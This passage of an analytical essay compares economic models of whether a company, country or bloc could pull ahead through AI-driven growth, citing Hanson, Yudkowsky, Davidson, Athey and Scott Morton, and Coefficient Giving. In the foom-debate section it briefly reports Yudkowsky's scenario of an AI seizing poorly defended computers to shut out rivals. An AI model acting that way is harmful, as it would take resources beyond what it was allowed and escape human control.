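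The paper is less consistent about productivity. In its introduction, yearly productivity growth falls from 0.4 to 0.22 percent without trade, but in its results it falls by 0.11 points, which would leave 0.29 percent. The paper's estimated income loss is also much larger than in an earlier estimate, in which self-sufficiency in 1860 would have reduced Britain's national income by about 6 percent. Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2014), in *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution*, find that the contrast between the 1760s and the 1850s holds under a wide range of assumptions.

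### Was Western Europe the real winner?

In *Britain Was Too Small*, the economist Robin Hanson infers from the 2008 paper that Britain was too small to support the Industrial Revolution by itself, and that the revolution happened at the scale of Western Europe. In his view, Britain gained little relative to its neighbours, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

The simulation doesn't support this, because it doesn't treat Western Europe as a separate region. It puts France and Germany in the same region as India and China. Clark and colleagues also assumed, rather than calculated, that average income in this region was equal to England's in the 1760s and 40 percent of Britain's in the 1850s. They do show that Britain needed trading partners, but a country can need its partners and still pull ahead of them. And if the winning unit included every partner Britain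 needed, it would include India.

Maddison's income estimates are a better test of Hanson's description. Britain's income per head was about 1.6 times Germany's in 1820, 1.75 times in 1870 and 1.35 times in 1913. Germany's was less than twice China's in 1820 and about six times China's in 1913. The description fits 1913 fairly well, but in 1870 Britain was still pulling away from Germany.

### Leaks against cumulative advantage

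Hanson used the same inference in a broader argument about transitions. In *Outside View of Singularity*, also from 2008, he counts perhaps four times when growth sped up sharply, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thinks those who started each transition gained less, relative to others, than those who started the one before. *History of Transition Inequality* gives an early example, in which a probably tiny lineage of multicellular organisms came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth.

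Hanson suggested three reasons why the advantage shrank. Growth speeds up faster than generations turn over, so a head start lasts fewer generations. People can pass on ideas, so a new method can spread without its inventors' descendants replacing everyone else. And groups that depend on one another find it harder to displace one another. He therefore expected the next transition to produce only moderate inequality. Four cases, two of them biological, are weak evidence for a forecast, and his example of interdependence is the doubtful inference about Western Europe. A reader also objected that people can take a new machine apart, whereas a company can keep its AI on its own servers.

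*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished an online exchange from late 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought this was a serious possibility. Hanson gave the example of several firms designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed what would make the best product much better than the rest.

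| Factor | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|
| Information leaks | Smaller, because rivals copy the best design |
| Shared standards | Smaller, because rivals can understand and use what leaks |
| Interdependence | Smaller, because the winner's suppliers gain too |
| Cumulative advantage | Larger, because winning once makes it easier to win again |

Hanson argued that the farming and industrial transitions produced less inequality mainly because of leaks, which shared standards had made more useful. This is a hypothesis, since he did not measure leaks in any period, but it fits the failure of Britain's export bans and the way French cotton mills learned from their neighbours.

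Hanson's main example from computing was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and other people developed its ideas. Hanson argues that this happened because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

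Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's mouse did not make his engineers much better at inventing, whereas an AI that improves AI research would speed up the development of its own successor. Yudkowsky thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. He also pointed out that rivals can share a design but not a computer, so an AI that seized poorly defended computers could keep others from using them. Hanson replied that he did not see why AI would have more cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools.

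Self-improving AI helps the leader only if it speeds up invention enough to outweigh faster copying. Suppose a leader's edge grows by 50 percent a year through its own research, while copying erodes it by 80 percent a year. The edge then shrinks at 30 percent a year. If self-improving AI doubles only the first rate, the edge grows at 20 percent a year. If it doubles both rates, the edge shrinks at 60 percent a year. So far, open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier even though AI labs now use AI for much of their programming.

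### When bigger economies grow faster

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy through economic growth, without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and sets aside the possibility that others would intervene by force.

Davidson imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could build more machines that work, use their output to build still more, and so grow faster as it got larger. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, Y:

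$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = kY \quad\Rightarrow\quad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Y₀ is output at the start, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. With k = 0.001, two economies that start at 25 and 15 develop like this:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2.5% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 100 | 10% | 27 | 2.7% | 3.7 |
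| 39 | 1,000 | 100% | 36 | 3.6% | 28 |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, about 27 years later. As growth accelerates, that lag makes an ever larger difference to output. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio between them would have stayed at 1.7.

The larger economy's output becomes infinite in year 40, so the equation can describe only the period before resources or technology run out. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. Larger economies also haven't reliably grown faster than smaller ones. Japan's economy, for example, gained on America's for much of the twentieth century.

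### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries that trade with one another grow partly as one economy. If the United States, which produces about 25 percent of world output, stopped trading and the other 75 percent formed a single bloc, the bloc would pull ahead. With the same k, the bloc would reach 750 after 12 years and the United States only 36. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can be sure of outgrowing everyone else.

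Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass 50 percent of world output because of its lead in AI. He points to the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output, although that took nearly four centuries. He multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, now 1 to 3, by eight to get 8 to 3, or about 72 percent of the total. But Britain's ratio rose only about 1.8-fold between 1820 and 1870, when steam was spreading. The same increase would take the United States to only 38 percent. AI could have a larger effect than steam, but the British precedent doesn't show that it will.

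A bloc is closer to the threshold. Davidson gives rough shares of world output of 25 percent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. These add up to 50.5 percent, so the bloc would fall below half if any member left. Adding South Korea would provide some margin, but adjusting for the lower prices in poorer countries would remove it, because China and India would then make up more of the total.

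### Borrowed inputs, copying and precedent

Even an economy with more than half of world output can't make everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced machines for printing chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If the United States had 60 percent of world output before the cutoff, it would still have 60 percent afterward, because output elsewhere would fall by the same proportion. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate better terms. If output were doubling every year or faster, it might recover quickly even from a large loss.

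This works only if the leader loses no more than the others. Suppose the United States produces 60 units of output and the rest of the world produces 40. If U.S. output falls to a quarter of its former level, or 15, because the country lacks chip equipment, and the rest of the world's output falls by half, to 20, the U.S. share drops from 60 to 43 percent. A leader that lacks a few vital inputs might need its allies even if its economy is larger than the rest of the world's.

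Davidson considers copying the most serious objection. The leader has to discover new technologies, while everyone else can learn from what it sells, publishes or fails to protect. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, whose announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. To prevent copying, the US government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales abroad, because a seller counts its own profit but not the reduction in America's future lead.

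Copying would also be hard to prevent because AI needs factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines an American AI telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots. A single AI supplier might take most of the profit, but if several competed, the German company might keep it. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

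How much a delay in copying matters depends on how fast the leader grows:

$$\text{leader's advantage} = 2^{\,\text{delay}/\text{doubling time}}$$

If the leader's output doubles every two years, it is 12 percent ahead of a rival that trails by four months. If output doubles every month, the leader produces 16 times as much as that rival. So copying that is fast enough to keep countries close together today could be far too slow later, unless AI speeds up the copying too.

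Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted some losses and made a well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc, or a small group that had seized power in the leading country might try to outgrow everyone.

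Members of such a bloc might fear being excluded later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners exclude the other 49, 26 of the remaining 51 can later exclude the other 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away. But by his figures the United States would make up 49.5 percent of the allied bloc. A small further gain would let it outgrow its allies, so they would have good reason to demand guarantees before joining.

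### Space and a single company

A country could also pull ahead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. According to Davidson, less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their economies, one with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the energy, and its share of output would stay the same. Its share would rise only if the first to arrive could claim much more than that and keep others out.

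Dividing the solar system's energy in proportion to economic output could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 percent of world output because its technology is ahead. The others should catch up as technology approaches its limits, but they may never do so if the leader has already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy. This assumes that the others can't or won't resist, although a rival with nuclear weapons wouldn't need a large economy to threaten the leader.

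In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, for example by automating its own research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. He puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, which is far too much for the company to buy.

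The company would therefore have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. If its capital doubles once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period soon after AGI, it ends up with only about $1.7 trillion.

Davidson considers the scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible. He later found it more plausible, because AI might improve itself well beyond AGI before the race to build machines began. A company would also find it easier than a country to refuse sales that help its rivals. But its government would have strong reasons to intervene, since the company's factories could also produce weapons.

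### When importing AI makes a country poorer

Most countries will be customers of the leading AI companies, whether or not one company or country outgrows the rest. Athey and Scott Morton show how such countries can lose. In the simplest version of their model, a small country has two industries that sell at world prices. Both employ skilled and unskilled workers, but only one uses AI, which it buys from a foreign supplier.

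A higher price for AI makes the industry that uses it shrink. This hurts the kind of worker that industry relies on more than the other industry does, and that can change twice as AI gets cheaper:

| Price of AI | The AI-using industry relies more on | A higher AI price makes the unskilled wage |
|---|---|---|
| High | Unskilled workers | Fall |
| Medium | Skilled workers, because AI has replaced many unskilled ones | Rise |
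| Very low | Unskilled workers, because AI has replaced many skilled ones too | Fall |

At very low AI prices, unskilled workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm", in which cheap AI pushes their wage below its pre-AI level and a price rise then lowers it further. People often assume the middle case, in which a price rise helps the workers AI replaces.

Their main model produces a similar result more directly. Firms that adopt AI stop using unskilled labour, and the displaced workers crowd into the other industry, where their wages fall. If the AI supplier then raises its price a little, no firm goes back to the old method, so the lost jobs don't return. The firms' products also become more expensive, so the displaced workers' lower wages buy less.

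For the country as a whole, living standards with AI, relative to living standards without it, are

$$\frac{W_{AI}}{W_0} = \left(\frac{m_0}{m_{AI}}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{F}{F+\varphi}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\sigma-1}}\left(\frac{Y_{AI}}{Y_0}\right)$$

The first factor is the benefit from lower production costs, m, in the industry that uses AI, which receives a share α of consumer spending. The second is the harm from fewer firms and therefore less variety. F is what a firm pays to enter the industry, φ is the AI supplier's extra charge for access, and σ is how easily buyers switch between products. The third factor is the change in national income, measured against prices in the other industry.

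For an invented example, let α be 0.5 and σ be 3. AI cuts production costs from 100 to 80, including what firms pay for each use. Without an access charge or any change in income, living standards rise by almost 12 percent. Now suppose the supplier's access charge is half of F and income falls by 3 percent because wages drop and the fees go abroad:

$$1.118 \times 0.904 \times 0.97 \approx 0.98$$

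The country is 2 percent poorer than it was without AI. Firms still adopt it as long as the old method would cost them at least 98, because they don't consider their effect on wages or where the fees go. The supplier has an incentive to raise its fees almost to the point where firms would stop adopting AI.

The model shows that such a loss is possible but does not measure how likely it is. It assumes a monopoly supplier, and competition from open-weight models would lower both charges. The supplier's home country receives these charges as income, though Athey and Scott Morton think many of its people may get little of that money if the profits go to a few owners.

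### How much a ten-year delay could cost poor countries

Poor countries could fall behind even if AI suppliers charged no more than their costs. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates what they would lose by adopting AI later than rich countries. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supports work on economic growth in poor countries. Its model divides the economy into tasks, with machines doing a fraction f of them and people doing the rest:

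$$Y = \frac{K^{f}\,L^{1-f}}{f^{f}\,(1-f)^{1-f}}$$

Doubling the number of machines raises output by 23 percent if machines do 30 percent of tasks, and by 87 percent if they do 90 percent. Machines can produce more machines much faster than a population can grow, so automation speeds up growth.

In the central scenario, the leading economies, including China, become fully automated within 15 years and eventually grow by 18 percent a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later. Coefficient Giving expects a delay partly because poor countries have expensive credit, unreliable electricity and fewer office jobs for AI to automate. Low wages also make automation less worthwhile. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $65,000 in Seattle, but not one who earns $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi.

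Coefficient Giving calculates the delay from how fast machines get cheaper:

$$\text{delay} = \text{years for machine costs to halve} \times \log_2(\text{cost disadvantage})$$

If machine costs halve every three years, a country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour adopts them about ten years later. The wage gap between Seattle and Lilongwe alone would imply a 15-year delay.

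After 25 years, the ten-year delay leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would be if these countries automated at the same time as the leaders. The estimate covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose incomes now average $4,200. The total loss over the period has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion, compared with yearly world output of about $110 trillion. Coefficient Giving estimates that each year cut from the delay is worth $42.6 trillion.

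These people would still become richer than they are today, but less rich than if they had adopted AI sooner, and they would lose ground to the countries that did.

Nearly all of the fivefold difference comes from two assumptions, that growth is 18 percent a year and that it lasts ten years, which together multiply income by 5.2. At 5 percent growth, income would multiply by only 1.6 over the same period. Coefficient Giving cites a forecast by AI experts of about 5 percent growth in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Most mainstream economists expect less, with AI adding only tenths of a percentage point to growth.

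The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that poor countries eventually automate as fully as rich ones. Comin and Mestieri found a widening gap in how intensively countries use technologies. Coefficient Giving accepts that poor countries might never catch up in automation, and notes that income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

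If growth then stays high everywhere, the fivefold gap becomes permanent. If the boost is temporary, poor countries catch up after the leaders slow down. They could also catch up faster by copying ideas for free, but Coefficient Giving doesn't want to rely on this because it expects many of the gains to come from expensive machines.

### What moves the answer from company to country to bloc

These models disagree mainly about whether others can copy the leader, whether the leader needs to trade, and whether AI replaces human labour.

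| | Copying | Trade | AI and labour | Who pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Not modelled | Free or almost absent | No automation | Britain, with its trading partners' help |
| Hanson | Easier than in earlier transitions | Spreads the gains | Not specified | Large regions, moderately |
| Davidson on a company | Takes rivals about nine months | A way to acquire capital | AI and robots replace it | The company, if its capital doubles monthly |
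| Davidson on a country or bloc | The leader blocks it | The leader can manage without it | AI and robots replace it | Whoever has over half of world output |
| Athey and Scott Morton | No rival to the supplier | The country imports AI | AI replaces unskilled workers | The foreign supplier |
| Coefficient Giving | Takes poor countries ten years | Left out | Machines replace nearly all of it | The leading economies |

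Whether a company or its country pulls ahead depends on how quickly other companies copy it. To pull ahead, the company in Davidson's model needs its capital to double every month if it has a nine-month lead, or every two weeks if it has a four-month lead, which is about how far open-weight models have recently been behind. If other companies in the same country catch up sooner than that, they share the gains, but the country can still outgrow the rest of the world.

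A country that produces less than half of world output, or lacks a vital input such as ASML's machines, needs trading partners to pull ahead, so the unit that pulls ahead becomes a bloc. The bloc doesn't pull ahead of outsiders if they can copy it quickly. Coefficient Giving's leading economies aren't a bloc in this sense, because they include both the United States and China. They share high wages or existing factories, which make automation worthwhile sooner.

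Whether countries behind the frontier have anything to bargain with depends on whether AI still needs their labour. In Davidson's German factory, American AI needs local workers and machines, so their owners can demand part of the gain. Coefficient Giving assumes that robots do most physical work, so cheap labour no longer attracts factories and poor countries are left mainly with minerals and tourism to sell. Davidson's argument involves both situations, one after the other. Foreign factories and workers spread the technology while AI still needs them, but growth accelerates without limit only once machines can replace the workers. The longer the first stage lasts, the more time other countries have to copy the technology and buy a share of the machines.
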